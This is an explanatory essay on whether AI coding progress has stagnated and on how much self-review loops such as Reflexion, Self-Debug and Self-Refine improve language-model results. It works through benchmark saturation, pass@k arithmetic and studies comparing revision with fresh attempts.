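# Is AI stagnant at engineering, and does reviewing and revising its own work let it solve more?

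## What is being disputed, and what would count as stagnation?

Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and people now use them to write software as well as prose. Self-refinement is a way to get better answers from a model by having it write a draft, criticise it and revise it, once or repeatedly. In March 2023 researchers reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, solved many more programming problems when it worked this way. Some people took the result as a sign that language models would keep becoming able to solve more kinds of problems. Others answered that AI had stalled, or that writing code is only one part of engineering.

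An agent is a language model that works in steps with tools. For example, it edits a file, runs the program, reads the error message and uses the result to choose its next step. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model that supplies the tools and some memory, and runs these steps in a loop. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave a model real software to repair, using an open-source scaffold for finding and editing code. They counted the whole sequence of steps as one attempt.

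A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed way of marking them. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 problems from the history of open-source Python projects. The model gets the original complaint and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes tests it cannot see. Most of the evidence in this dispute concerns software, largely because software is easy to mark automatically.

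### Three meanings of "stagnant"

The leading finding of the *2026 AI Index Report* (Stanford HAI, 2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, is that AI capability "is not plateauing". Another 2026 survey from the institute, AI100, was written by an expert panel that meets every five years. The panel calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented, according to the findings reproduced in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026). But *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) says the panel also found that the method behind recent advances, using ever more data and computing power, is running short of both, and that AI's economic effect does not yet show in macroeconomic data or company returns.

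All of this can be true at once, because "stagnant" covers at least three claims. It can mean that scores on a fixed test have stopped rising, that the hardest task any model can solve has stopped getting harder, or that models have stopped becoming more useful in real work, whatever their scores.

Scores can nearly plateau on one benchmark while models improve quickly on harder tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that leading models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set of longer and more realistic tasks, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

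The older test moved so little because scores had little room left to rise. OpenAI had engineers audit 138 of the 500 problems, all of which an earlier model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. A model that failed those 82 and solved every other problem would score about 84%, and the score was already 80.9%. Models could score above 84%, since they had seen some of the solutions in training. Stanford HAI puts the top score on this benchmark at near 100%, which is hard to square with OpenAI's more exact figure. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken and withdrew its advice to use it, which makes the level of 80.3% doubtful. A rise of 57 points on the same tasks is much harder to explain by broken tasks alone.

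Even a test without faults can't measure much progress once models score near its maximum. HumanEval, introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), is a set of 164 short, handwritten programming exercises. If one model scores 95% on it and another 97%, the difference is about three exercises, and sampling error alone can produce a gap of four points. Even a far more capable model could score at most five points above the weaker one.

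Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the ceiling. If the models cluster well below the ceiling, they call the benchmark stagnated, and a new kind of model may still separate the scores. They rated 29 of 60 benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated. That count is uncertain, because when they changed how much weight the index gives to test size, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands, although the ranking hardly changed. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it cannot by itself distinguish a benchmark that models have nearly solved from one on which they are all stuck.

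Usefulness can lag behind both scores and difficulty. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares records of AI use inside OpenAI and Google with extrapolations from benchmarks. On Naam's reading, models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after an adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools) and 9 minutes at Google. The extrapolations would suggest six to nine hours. The OpenAI figures still rise, but far more slowly than forecast, so Naam's complaint is about the pace of progress.

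None of these measures comes in equal units of ability, which limits what anyone can conclude from the slope of a graph. Five points near the bottom of a benchmark may reflect a few easy exercises, while five points near the top may reflect problems that no earlier model could solve, or just some badly written tests. Indexes that merge many benchmarks into one number have the same problem, because their makers have to assume a curve that converts scores into ability, and another curve that fits about as well would space the models differently. Task length is measured in minutes, but going from ten minutes to twenty may not be the same gain in ability as going from ten hours to twenty. The same data can also look like a steep exponential on a linear axis and a straight line on a logarithmic one.

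If one model beats another on a sound test, it is probably better at that kind of work, even if nobody can tell by how much. Stagnation in the strict sense means that new models are no better than old ones, so a ranking is enough to test it. Changing the scale of the scores can't turn a flat line into a rising one. The weaker claim that progress is slowing down is harder to test, because a suitable choice of scale can make almost any steady rise look like a slowdown.

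### What it means to be able to solve a problem

A language model can give different answers to the same question on different tries, so its ability to solve a problem is described by how often it succeeds. Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is.

If a model solves a problem on 10% of its attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88%. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a single problem with success chance p, it is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

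That formula gives badly wrong results for a benchmark's average score, because the chance of success differs enormously between exercises. On HumanEval, Chen and colleagues found that Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, solved 28.8% of the exercises with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. If every exercise had had the same 28.8% chance, 100 samples would have solved practically all of them. For three exercises that Chen and colleagues print as examples, the chances are 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. At 0.005, 100 attempts produce a correct answer only about 39% of the time.

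There is a smaller trap in that p is itself an estimate. Chen and colleagues therefore draw n samples, at least as many as k, count the c correct ones, and work out what share of all possible groups of k samples contains a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b things from a. With 2 correct samples out of 20 and k = 5, this gives 45%. The shortcut with p = 0.1 gives 41%, and on average it is too low.

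Coverage is the share of problems that a system solves at least once when it may try many times. Brown and colleagues note that in programming this is the same as pass@k over a whole benchmark. They ran a fairly weak model on a subset of SWE-bench and raised the share of solved problems from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, without changing the model. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. The word "coverage" is slightly misleading, and *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) prefers "average success rate", because a problem is not simply solved or unsolved after k tries.

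Reliability is how often a system solves a problem that it is able to solve. Two models with the same pass@1 can differ completely in reliability. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of solving each of 100 problems, while another always solves the same ten and never the other ninety. Both score about 10% on a single run. Repeated runs reveal the difference. With 20 attempts per problem, the first model solves about 88 problems at least once, while the second still solves ten. But the second is the better choice for anyone who needs one of those ten solved in a single run. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks by whether an agent solves them on every run, on some runs or on none, and counts only success on every run as reliable.

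The case for stagnation may be strongest on reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. They found that accuracy rose but reliability improved only slightly. Agents that could solve a task often failed to do so again. Their overall score is broader than the definition above, because it also measures whether an agent copes with a reworded request and whether its stated confidence matches its results. Their tasks were general assistance and customer service, not engineering. Reliability matters in engineering too, because an agent that succeeds nine times in ten and fails unpredictably can be a good assistant to someone who checks its work but is unacceptable if nobody does.

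### The optimistic argument and two replies

Step by step, the case for expecting self-review to widen the range of solvable problems goes like this:

1. A model's first draft often contains errors.
2. The model can find those errors.
3. It can repair them.
4. Repeating the review and the repair brings within reach problems that were out of reach before.

Hardly anyone disputes that a model's first drafts contain errors, and any pass@1 below 100% on a sound test confirms it. It is much less obvious whether the model can find those errors. The relevant evidence compares review with and without an outside check, meaning information about the answer that does not come from the model's own assessment, such as a test result or a compiler error.

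Brown and colleagues found that the share of mathematics problems for which a small model produced at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. They then tried to pick out the right answer without an answer key, by majority vote or by using a second model trained to score answers. The largest gain from any of these methods over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%, so they often failed to select a correct answer when there was one. This shows that producing a correct answer and recognising one are different abilities, but it does not settle what current models can do with their own drafts, because neither method is self-criticism and the model dates from 2024.

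A measure of repair has to count both the wrong answers a model corrects and the right answers it makes wrong.

Showing that a model can solve new problems requires the most demanding test. Suppose the model that is right on 10% of attempts becomes right on 60% once it reviews its work. That would be a large practical gain, but 20 independent attempts without review would already have included a correct answer 88% of the time. The model could already solve the problem, and review made it more reliable. To show that the range itself has grown, a researcher needs problems that the model fails over a great many independent attempts and then solves through revision, with a comparable amount of compute. Even this would not show that the range keeps widening over years of successive models, because a technique could widen it once and then do nothing more.

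People have claimed for a while that AI capability has stalled. Lovely (2025), in *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, recalls that the day after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, with large gains on technical benchmarks, readers could find headlines in four major news outlets suggesting that progress was slowing. Ruthenis (2025) made a fuller case a few months later in *A Bear Case*, expecting larger models to bring only subtle improvements. Ruthenis also expected that reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training adjusts it towards those that score well, would not carry over in any important way from subjects where answers are easy to check to subjects where they are not. Ruthenis argued that software agents break down once a codebase becomes complex enough.

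Ruthenis also said that if models solved mathematics, the forecast's remaining predictions might fail too. By November 2026 the AI100 panel, in Smith's list, counted mathematics and software development among the fields that AI is already transforming. This is evidence against the forecast by Ruthenis's own standard, but it is weaker evidence against the worry about work that is hard to check, because mathematics and code are the two subjects where checking is easiest.

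Someone who makes the reply about implementation concedes more. They can accept all four premises, and that models improve every year, and still point out that implementation means turning a *settled* specification into working code or a working design. Somebody has to settle the specification first, and benchmarks mostly test the work that comes after. OpenAI observes that the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro come from issues and pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) that people wrote for each other, often over long exchanges, and that the remaining text and tests do not always make a clean, self-contained task. So a higher score on such tasks cannot answer this reply. The evidence has to come from work whose specification is not yet settled, and has to show whether maintainers accept what models write and whether teams that use models finish their projects sooner.

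## How does a model review its own work, and what did GPT-4 gain from it?

The optimistic argument started from a few experiments in the spring of 2023. GPT-4 is now more than three years old, and nobody can infer from its scores how current models perform. The details still matter because the figures people quoted came from different models and baselines, and only some of the loops included feedback on whether an answer was right.

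### How the loops work

Reflexion, the method behind the GPT-4 claim, has a model try a task, write down why it failed and try again. Shinn, Labash and Gopinath (2023), in *Reflexion*, introduced it, and a larger team, Shinn, Cassano and colleagues (2023), published the final version under the same main title. The loop has five steps:

1. The model makes an attempt. It writes a program, answers a question or plays through a text game.
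2. An evaluator decides whether the attempt succeeded. This can be a game engine, an answer key or a set of tests.
3. If the attempt failed, the model gets the attempt and the verdict, and writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to do differently.
4. The scaffold stores the reflection in a memory. In the first version this held at most three reflections, so that the text stayed short enough for the model to read.
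5. The model starts again from the beginning, with the stored reflections in front of it.

The loop ends when an attempt passes or the attempts run out. The model itself does not change. *Code for the approach proposed in Reflexion*, the description of the researchers' early code, calls the method "a simple retry technique", which is a fair summary.

In programming exercises, the model must not have access to the tests that decide its score, so Reflexion evaluates its drafts with tests the model writes itself. Each test is a line that gives an input and the output the function should return. The model writes at most six tests in the published version, and the scaffold runs them on the draft.

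Here is a made-up example. The task is to return the second largest *distinct* number in a list, and every list has at least two different numbers in it. The first draft sorts the list and takes the last number but one:

```
def second_largest(numbers):
    return sorted(numbers)[-2]
```

For the list [1, 2, 3], this correctly returns 2. For [5, 5, 3], the sorted list is [3, 5, 5], so the function returns 5 instead of 3. Suppose the model has written a test for each list. The scaffold runs both tests and reports to the model that the second failed because the function returned 5 where the test expected 3. The model writes a reflection saying that sorting keeps duplicates, so a repeated maximum fills the top two places, and that the next version should remove duplicates first. The scaffold stores this reflection, and the next attempt is `sorted(set(numbers))[-2]`, where `set` drops the duplicates.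 Both tests pass and the loop stops. The benchmark's own tests, which run only after the loop stops, decide whether the exercise counts as solved.

This can go wrong in two ways. If the model's function doesn't handle duplicates, its tests may not check for them either, so the faulty draft passes. The model may also misread the task and write a test that expects 5 for [5, 5, 3]. A correct function then fails, and the loop keeps sending it back for revision until the model breaks it.

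*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used tests that came with the benchmark instead of asking the model to write any. In its method, Self-Debug, the model writes a program, the scaffold runs it, and the model explains the code in words. The model then uses the explanation and the results of the run to write the next draft. Programmers do something similar when they explain their code line by line to a rubber duck to find bugs. In the example above, the explanation might read "sorts all the numbers, including repeats, and returns the last but one". Comparing that with the word "distinct" in the task could reveal the bug even without a failed test. The researchers allowed ten rounds, but most successful repairs took no more than three.

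*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had a model review its work without running any code. The model wrote a draft, criticised it and revised it, for up to four rounds, with all the earlier drafts and criticisms in view. (Self-Refine is one form of self-refinement. Reflexion and Self-Debug are others.) In one example, the draft is a function that adds up the numbers from 1 to N in a loop. The model's criticism is that the loop is slow and that the formula n(n + 1)/2 would be better, and the revision uses the formula. The draft already gave the right sum, so the revision made the function faster but not more correct. To fix the function for the second largest number, the model would have to notice the problem with duplicates just by reading the code.

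### Which loops found out whether the answer was right

The scores below are for the same model with and without review. MBPP is a set of short Python exercises, and in the TransCoder problems, the model translates a function from C++ into Python.

| Test | Model | What the loop learned about an answer | Without review | With review | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlfWorld (text game) | GPT-3 | The game engine's verdict | 75%, with retries | 97% | Shinn and colleagues |
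| HotPotQA (questions) | GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 | Whether it matched the answer key | 34%, with retries | 54% | Shinn and colleagues |
| HumanEval | GPT-4 | Results of tests the model wrote itself | 80.1% | 91.0% | Shinn and colleagues |
| MBPP | GPT-4 | Results of tests the model wrote itself | 80.1% | 77.1% | Shinn and colleagues |
| TransCoder | GPT-4 | Results of all ten tests used for marking | 77.3% | 90.4% | Xinyun Chen and colleagues |
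| MBPP | GPT-4 | Result of one of the three tests | 72.8% | 80.6% | Xinyun Chen and colleagues |
| MBPP, code not run | GPT-4 | Nothing | 72.8% | 76.4% | Xinyun Chen and colleagues |
| School mathematics | GPT-4 | Nothing | 92.9% | 93.1% | Madaan and colleagues |
| Making code faster | GPT-4 | Nothing | 27.3% | 36.0% | Madaan and colleagues |

AlfWorld is a text game in which the player does household jobs, such as chilling a tomato in the fridge. After every action, the scaffold checked the game engine to see whether the job was done. It also ended an attempt and prompted the model to reflect if the model kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. HotPotQA consists of questions that need facts from several Wikipedia pages. For these, the scaffold compared each answer with the answer key and reported any that were wrong. Both experiments retried only the failures,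 so retrying could not lower the score.

Retrying raises such a score even without reflection, so Shinn and colleagues also ran the same agent with plain retries. On AlfWorld it solved 63% of the 134 games at the first attempt and 75% after retries. With reflection it solved all but four games (97%) in 12 trials. So about 12 points of the 34-point gain came from trying again, and reflection accounts for at most the other 22. Its share may be somewhat less, because each run stopped once a trial brought no improvement, and the run without reflection may have stopped earlier.

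In one game printed in full, the agent has to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picks up the mug, goes to the wrong desk and fails. It then writes that it should have found the lamp first, and that the lamp is on desk 1. It succeeds on the second trial. Without reflection it succeeds on the sixth, so at least in this game, reflection helped the agent succeed sooner but wasn't necessary for it to succeed.

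On HotPotQA, reflection raised the agent's accuracy from 32% on its first trial to 54% after seven, while plain retries added no correct answers. Since six more attempts at each failed question produced nothing new, the retries were probably close copies of each other, which makes them a weak baseline. Independent attempts would have been harder to beat.

The model had less information to work with in the HumanEval loop. Running a program shows what it outputs, but the expected outputs came from the model itself. The check was therefore only partly external, and its value depended on whether the tests were right.

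Xinyun Chen and colleagues measured most directly how much running the code helps, because they repeated their experiments without running it. On the TransCoder problems, GPT-4 gained 13.1 points when the loop ran the tests and at most 1.1 when it did not. The same ten tests decided the score, so any program that passed them in the loop was certain to be scored as correct. On MBPP, where the scaffold showed the model one test and hid two, GPT-4 gained 7.8 points when the loop ran the code and at most 3.6 when it did not. Codex, an older model, fell from 61.4% to 57.6% on MBPP when it judged its own code right or wrong without running it and rewrote what it judged wrong.

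Shinn and colleagues found a similar drop with GPT-4. On 50 of the hardest HumanEval problems, in versions for the programming language Rust, GPT-4 solved 60% directly, 68% with the full loop, and 52% when it reflected without any tests. The gain and the drop are each only four problems, so either could be due to chance, though the drop fits the result for Codex.

Self-Refine barely improved results in school mathematics, which Madaan and colleagues traced to poor feedback. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was that everything looked good. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose to more than five points. They also examined 35 cases from mathematics and code optimisation in which the review had failed to improve the draft, and found that the fault usually lay in the review rather than the rewriting. The review put the error in the wrong place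 in 33% of these cases and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. The model carried out good advice badly in only 6%.

Self-Refine did better at making slow programs faster, where there is usually something to improve and the model doesn't first have to work out whether anything is wrong. The criticism seems to have helped too. ChatGPT sped up 23.9% of the programs on its first attempt, 24.8% when it revised its work without criticism, and 27.5% when it wrote specific criticism before revising.

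Eric Jang, a robotics researcher, tried an even simpler method in March 2023. Jang gave GPT-4 a task and then asked whether its answer met the assignment. When the task was to write a poem that did not rhyme, GPT-4 wrote one that did. After Jang's question, it replied that the poem rhymed and wrote a better one that still had a few rhymes. GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude of the time both answered that their rhyming poems met the assignment.

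GPT-4 also failed a river-crossing puzzle in which Jang had changed the usual rule about which passengers could not be left alone together. On review, it identified the changed rule but proposed the same wrong first move. It also multiplied 53,467 by 76,935 incorrectly, agreed that the product was wrong, and gave another wrong one. Jang called these trials anecdotal but was still fairly convinced that models criticise answers better than they produce them. Asking "is that answer correct?" also gives the model a hint when the person asking already knows that it isn't. Jang checked for this with products of small numbers, and GPT-4 kept its correct answers, but small products are an easy test.

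### Why 67% became 80%

Each of HumanEval's 164 exercises gives the name and inputs of a Python function and a short description of what it should do. Mark Chen and colleagues, who made the benchmark, wrote 7.7 tests per exercise on average. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023) describes the exercises as about as hard as simple software interview questions.

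The version of *Reflexion* (2023) released on 20 March had no programming results. The HumanEval claim came days later from a separate project, *Mastering HumanEval with Reflexion*, which the researchers described as a spin-off with a looser criterion for success than the paper's. They reported that GPT-4 scored 88% with Reflexion and 67% without it. They also reran the experiment and posted the outputs online with a script that checks them against HumanEval's own tests, so there is little reason to doubt the 88%.

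The 67% baseline is more of a problem. It came from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), so the comparison was between scores from two teams' set-ups. The prompt wording, the model version and how the scaffold extracts the function from the reply can all move a HumanEval score by several points. In the published paper, GPT-4 gets 80% without Reflexion and 91% with it. The likeliest explanation for the new baseline is that Shinn and colleagues ran GPT-4 themselves, under conditions closer to those of the loop. The gain shrank from about 34 exercises to about 18, so roughly half of the original effect was a difference in baselines.

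A gain of 18 exercises out of 164 is still too large to put down to luck. But this compares one draft with a loop that may write several drafts and run tests on them, so it can't separate the effect of reflection from the effect of extra attempts. OpenAI's report lists GPT-3.5 at 48.1% on HumanEval, and at 65.8% with CodeT, a method in which a model writes many programs and tests and picks a program that agrees with the tests. CodeT doesn't have the model criticize or revise its work. The two scores probably don't come from identical set-ups either, but they suggest that self-written tests can help a lot on their own.

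MBPP has 974 exercises, most of them described in one sentence, and the average solution is 6.8 lines long. Self-written tests hurt GPT-4 on this benchmark, where it scored three points lower with Reflexion than without. Some of the drop may be chance. But the loop can lose points only by replacing correct programs with wrong ones, which happens when a test wrongly fails a correct program. A test that wrongly passes a faulty program only ends the loop too early, which can prevent a gain but can't lower the score.

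One-sentence descriptions make wrong tests more likely because they leave so much unspecified. Xinyun Chen and colleagues found that more than a tenth of the first drafts on MBPP could be fixed just by swapping the order of the function's inputs or matching their types. A real test reveals this mistake at once, but a model that got the order wrong can repeat the mistake in the tests it writes. GPT-4 gained almost eight points on MBPP when it had one real test to run.

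All the HumanEval percentages are probably somewhat too high as well. *Large Language Models for Code Summarization* (2024) reports that a later version, HumanEval+, has 80 times as many tests, which showed that the original tests had often overstated the models' performance. This affects the scores both with and without review, and it isn't clear how it changes the difference between them.

### What the press made of it

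The 30% in New Atlas' *GPT-4 becomes 30% more accurate when asked to critique itself* is roughly the relative increase from 67% to 88%. The published figures give a relative increase of 14%. The improvement looks larger when measured by errors, because the share of exercises GPT-4 got wrong fell by more than half, from 20% to 9%.

The article also credited GPT-4 with the results on HotPotQA and AlfWorld, including a rise from about 73% to 97% on AlfWorld. Shinn and colleagues had run those experiments on GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Readers of the headline would also have thought that asking the model to review its work was enough, but a game engine signaled success in AlfWorld, and an answer key caught every mistake on HotPotQA. The article did explain that GPT-4 wrote tests for its programs. It described the HumanEval problems as ones the model had never seen, but the problems had been public since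 2021, so nobody outside OpenAI could be sure of that.

### From exercises to engineering

The 2023 result most useful for engineering is that GPT-4 could often repair a short program once it saw what the program did when it ran. Programmers spend a good deal of their time on such repairs. None of the GPT-4 experiments compared review and revision with many independent attempts at the newly solved problems, so they can't show whether review let GPT-4 solve problems that were otherwise beyond it or only made it more reliable. Researchers have since tested self-correction without outside checks and models trained to review their work.

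The exercises were also tiny. A seven-line function doesn't have to fit in with older code, and no other team depends on it. Reflection also hardly helped when the obstacle lay outside the model's own reasoning. Shinn and colleagues tried Reflexion on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find and buy what a customer describes. After four trials the score had risen from 33% to 35% with reflection and from 33% to 34% without it, and they stopped the experiment. They blamed the failure largely on the shop's search engine, which the agent could not improve by thinking about its mistakes.

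Every exercise also came with a clear specification. In the made-up example, the word "distinct" means the function should return 3 for [5, 5, 3]. A colleague who asks for "the second largest number" may want 5 or 3, depending on what the number is for. If the model guesses, it will write the same guess into its tests, so they will pass even if the guess is wrong.

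## Does self-review help without an outside check?

A model that revises its answers will sometimes turn a right answer into a wrong one, so self-review can lower a score as well as raise it. Five quantities decide the outcome:

- *p* is the share of first answers that are right.
- *d* is the share of wrong answers that the reviewer flags.
- *r* is the share of flagged wrong answers that the revision repairs.
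- *f* is the share of right answers that the reviewer flags by mistake.
- *b* is the share of wrongly flagged right answers that the revision breaks.

Wrong answers make up 1 − p of the total, and review repairs a fraction dr of them. Right answers make up p of the total, and review breaks a fraction fb of them. So:

change in accuracy = (1 − p)dr − pfb

For illustration, if d = 0.5, r = 0.4, f = 0.1 and b = 0.5, the reviewer repairs 20% of wrong answers and breaks 5% of right ones. If 60 of 100 first answers are right, it repairs 8 of the 40 wrong ones and breaks 3 of the 60 right ones, for a gain of 5 points. If 90 are right, it repairs 2 of the 10 wrong ones and breaks an average of 4.5 of the 90 right ones, for a loss of 2.5 points. Gains and losses cancel when 80% of first answers are right, so if first answers improve beyond that, the reviewer must improve too or review will lower the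 score.

Self-review has more difficulty raising the score when more of the first answers are already right. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that review breaks even when the repair rate dr is p/(1 − p) times the break rate fb, where p is the share of first answers that are right. That multiple is 3 when 75% of first answers are right and 19 when 95% are. At 95%, a reviewer that breaks more than one in 19 right answers lowers the score even if it repairs every error.

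Something similar happened to two real models. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) had 29 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) revise their answers without any new information. Llama 3.1 8B started with 17.4% of its answers to school mathematics problems right. It repaired 35.0% of its wrong answers and broke 19.1% of its right ones, which raised its accuracy by 25.5 points. The larger Llama 3.1 70B started with 89.3% of its answers right on a test of yes-or-no questions about a text. It also repaired 35.0% of its wrong answers and broke only 5.4% of its right ones, but its accuracy fell by 1.1 points because it had far more right answers to break than wrong ones to repair. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and test.

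Repeating the review does not avoid this problem. If the repair and break rates stay the same from round to round, accuracy settles at dr/(dr + fb), whether it started above or below that level. For the illustrative reviewer, the limit is 80%, and each round closes a quarter of the remaining gap. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives this limit and reports an experiment with Llama 3 8B in which different starting accuracies all led to the same final one. The last step of the optimistic argument was that repeated review and repair would bring new problems within reach, but with constant rates, any gains from repetition soon stop.

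The formula's total is correct by definition, but splitting the repair rate into flagging and fixing assumes that models flag errors before fixing them. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) uses the same split for small models, but *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) shows that it doesn't always fit. One Claude model recognised only 10.1% of its errors when it had to judge its answers, but corrected 29.1% when it had to revise them. GPT-3.5 recognised 81.5% and corrected 26.8%. The Claude model corrected more errors than it recognised, so some of its repairs must have come simply from answering again. Measuring the overall repair and break rates is safer than inferring them from how well a model spots errors.

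In the same experiments, the most accurate model, a DeepSeek model that got 94% right, corrected only 16.7% of its errors, a smaller share than the two weaker models did. That figure is based on few errors. But the errors a strong model still makes are plausibly the hard ones, in which case the repair rate falls as accuracy rises, while the rate needed under the formula goes up.

### The case against unaided review in 2023

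The best-known negative result comes from Huang, Chen and colleagues in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). They noticed that earlier experiments, including Reflexion's on HotPotQA, had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising, and they ran the same kind of loop with and without the key. GPT-4 initially got 95.5% of 200 school mathematics problems right. Its score rose to 97.5% with the key, but without it fell to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two.

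Reitich calculates from these totals how many answers GPT-4 repaired and how many it broke. It had 191 right answers before review and 183 after one round. Only nine answers were wrong to begin with, so it repaired at most nine and broke between 8 and 17. With the answer key, GPT-4 revised only wrong answers, so the rise to 195 means it repaired exactly four. It could therefore fix almost half of its errors when something else identified them, but without that help it broke eight more answers than it repaired.

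Part of the damage may have come from the wording of the request. The example prompts in Huang and colleagues' paper ask the model to find problems with its answer, which suggests that there are some. They also tried three more neutral requests on GPT-4 Turbo, a later version. With the best of these, its score fell from 91.5% before review to 91.0% after, a difference of one question in 200. So careful wording can avoid most of the loss, but none of the wordings produced a gain. Similarly, in 2026 Zhang tried five requests on 11 models with the yes-or-no questions, and all five lowered average accuracy. The neutral request did the least harm, and the ones that pushed the model to change its answer did the most.

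Wording also explains most of the gain from Self-Refine on one task, in which the model had to write a text using all of 20 to 30 given concepts. Review raised the share of concepts it used from 44% to 67%. But the first instruction hadn't made it clear that the text had to include every concept, while the request for criticism asked about missing ones. When Huang and colleagues added the requirement to the first instruction, GPT-3.5 used 81.8% of the concepts without any review. Reviewing with Self-Refine's method then lowered the figure to 75.1%.

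### Repair or a fresh attempt?

Review takes extra calls to the model that could have gone to fresh attempts, so a fair test gives both methods the same number of calls. Huang and colleagues did this for debate, a method in which several copies of a model read each other's answers and revise their own. With nine responses in total, debate between copies of GPT-3.5 answered 83.0% of school mathematics problems correctly, while taking the most common of nine independent answers got 88.2% right.

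Majority voting is easy when the answer is a number, but two correct programs rarely look the same. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, therefore used the benchmark's full set of tests to pick out correct programs, whichever method had produced them. Their comparison went as follows:

1. The model writes several programs independently, and the scaffold runs the tests on each.
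2. For each program that fails, the model sees the error message, explains what went wrong and writes a repaired program.
3. The budget is the total number of programs, counting first drafts and repairs alike.
4. The baseline is pass@k for the same model, with k equal to that total and no repairs.

Ten drafts with one repair each make 20 programs, so the baseline is 20 independent attempts (pass@20). On 300 tasks from APPS, a set of mostly interview and competition problems, GPT-4 solved 5% more tasks with drafts and repairs than with independent attempts. With two drafts and ten repairs of each, it solved 3% fewer than with 22 independent attempts. The best setting beat independent attempts by 8%. GPT-3.5 gained almost nothing on the whole set, but on the competition problems alone it did up to 34% better than its low baseline.

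Many drafts with few repairs probably worked best because a draft that takes the wrong approach stays wrong however often the model patches it, and more drafts give a better chance that one is nearly right. Comparing by the number of programs slightly favours repair, since that count leaves out the explanations the model also has to write. Olausson and colleagues repeated the comparison with a limit on total text and found the same trends.

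These experiments had an outside check, so GPT-4 never had to find out whether a program was wrong. It still had to work out why, and this was its weak point. GPT-3.5 did better when GPT-4 explained its failed programs than when it explained them itself or made fresh attempts. Olausson and colleagues then had 16 programmers explain 40 of GPT-4's failed programs, with two programmers for each. GPT-4's repairs passed the tests 33.3% of the time when it followed its own explanations and 52.6% of the time when it followed the programmers'. On competition problems, the rates were 3.7% and 14.7%. Of GPT-4's 80 explanations, 32 were plainly wrong, compared with 7 of the programmers', and GPT-4 never expressed doubt about its explanations.

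A gain of 5% to 8% is weak evidence that review widens the range of solvable problems, since fresh attempts solved nearly as many tasks. But in this comparison, tests were available to choose among the attempts. Someone with 20 programs and no tests can't simply pick the one that works, so one well-reviewed program may be worth more to them than 20 unreviewed ones.

### Are newer models better reviewers?

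The 2023 experiments used models that are weak by current standards. Since then, companies have trained models to reason at length before they answer, and these models often check their own steps. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models, many of them of this kind, on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including mathematics, law and the humanities. The model GPT-4.1 marks each answer against that problem's checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and the answer passes only if it meets all of them. The models could revise each answer up to four times. In one version they got no feedback and decided when to stop, and in the other they were told which criteria they had missed.

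| Model | First answer | After unaided revision | After guided revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |

Unaided revision changed none of the 34 models' scores by more than three points. So the newer models mostly avoided spoiling right answers, as GPT-4 had done, but they also fixed almost no wrong ones. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 70% less reasoning on its later turns than on its first. In the example that Lee and colleagues print, it briefly checks that its answer is consistent and declares it finished.

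The high guided scores overstate what ordinary feedback would do. Lee and colleagues made most of the checklists from reference answers, so a missed criterion can give away part of the solution. In a third version of the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the whole checklist but no advice on how to improve its answer, and its score rose from 29.5% to 75.8%. It could do much of the necessary work once it had a list of what a good answer contains. It had lacked both the ability to find its own mistakes and knowledge of what the examiner wanted, which it could not have learned by rereading its answer.

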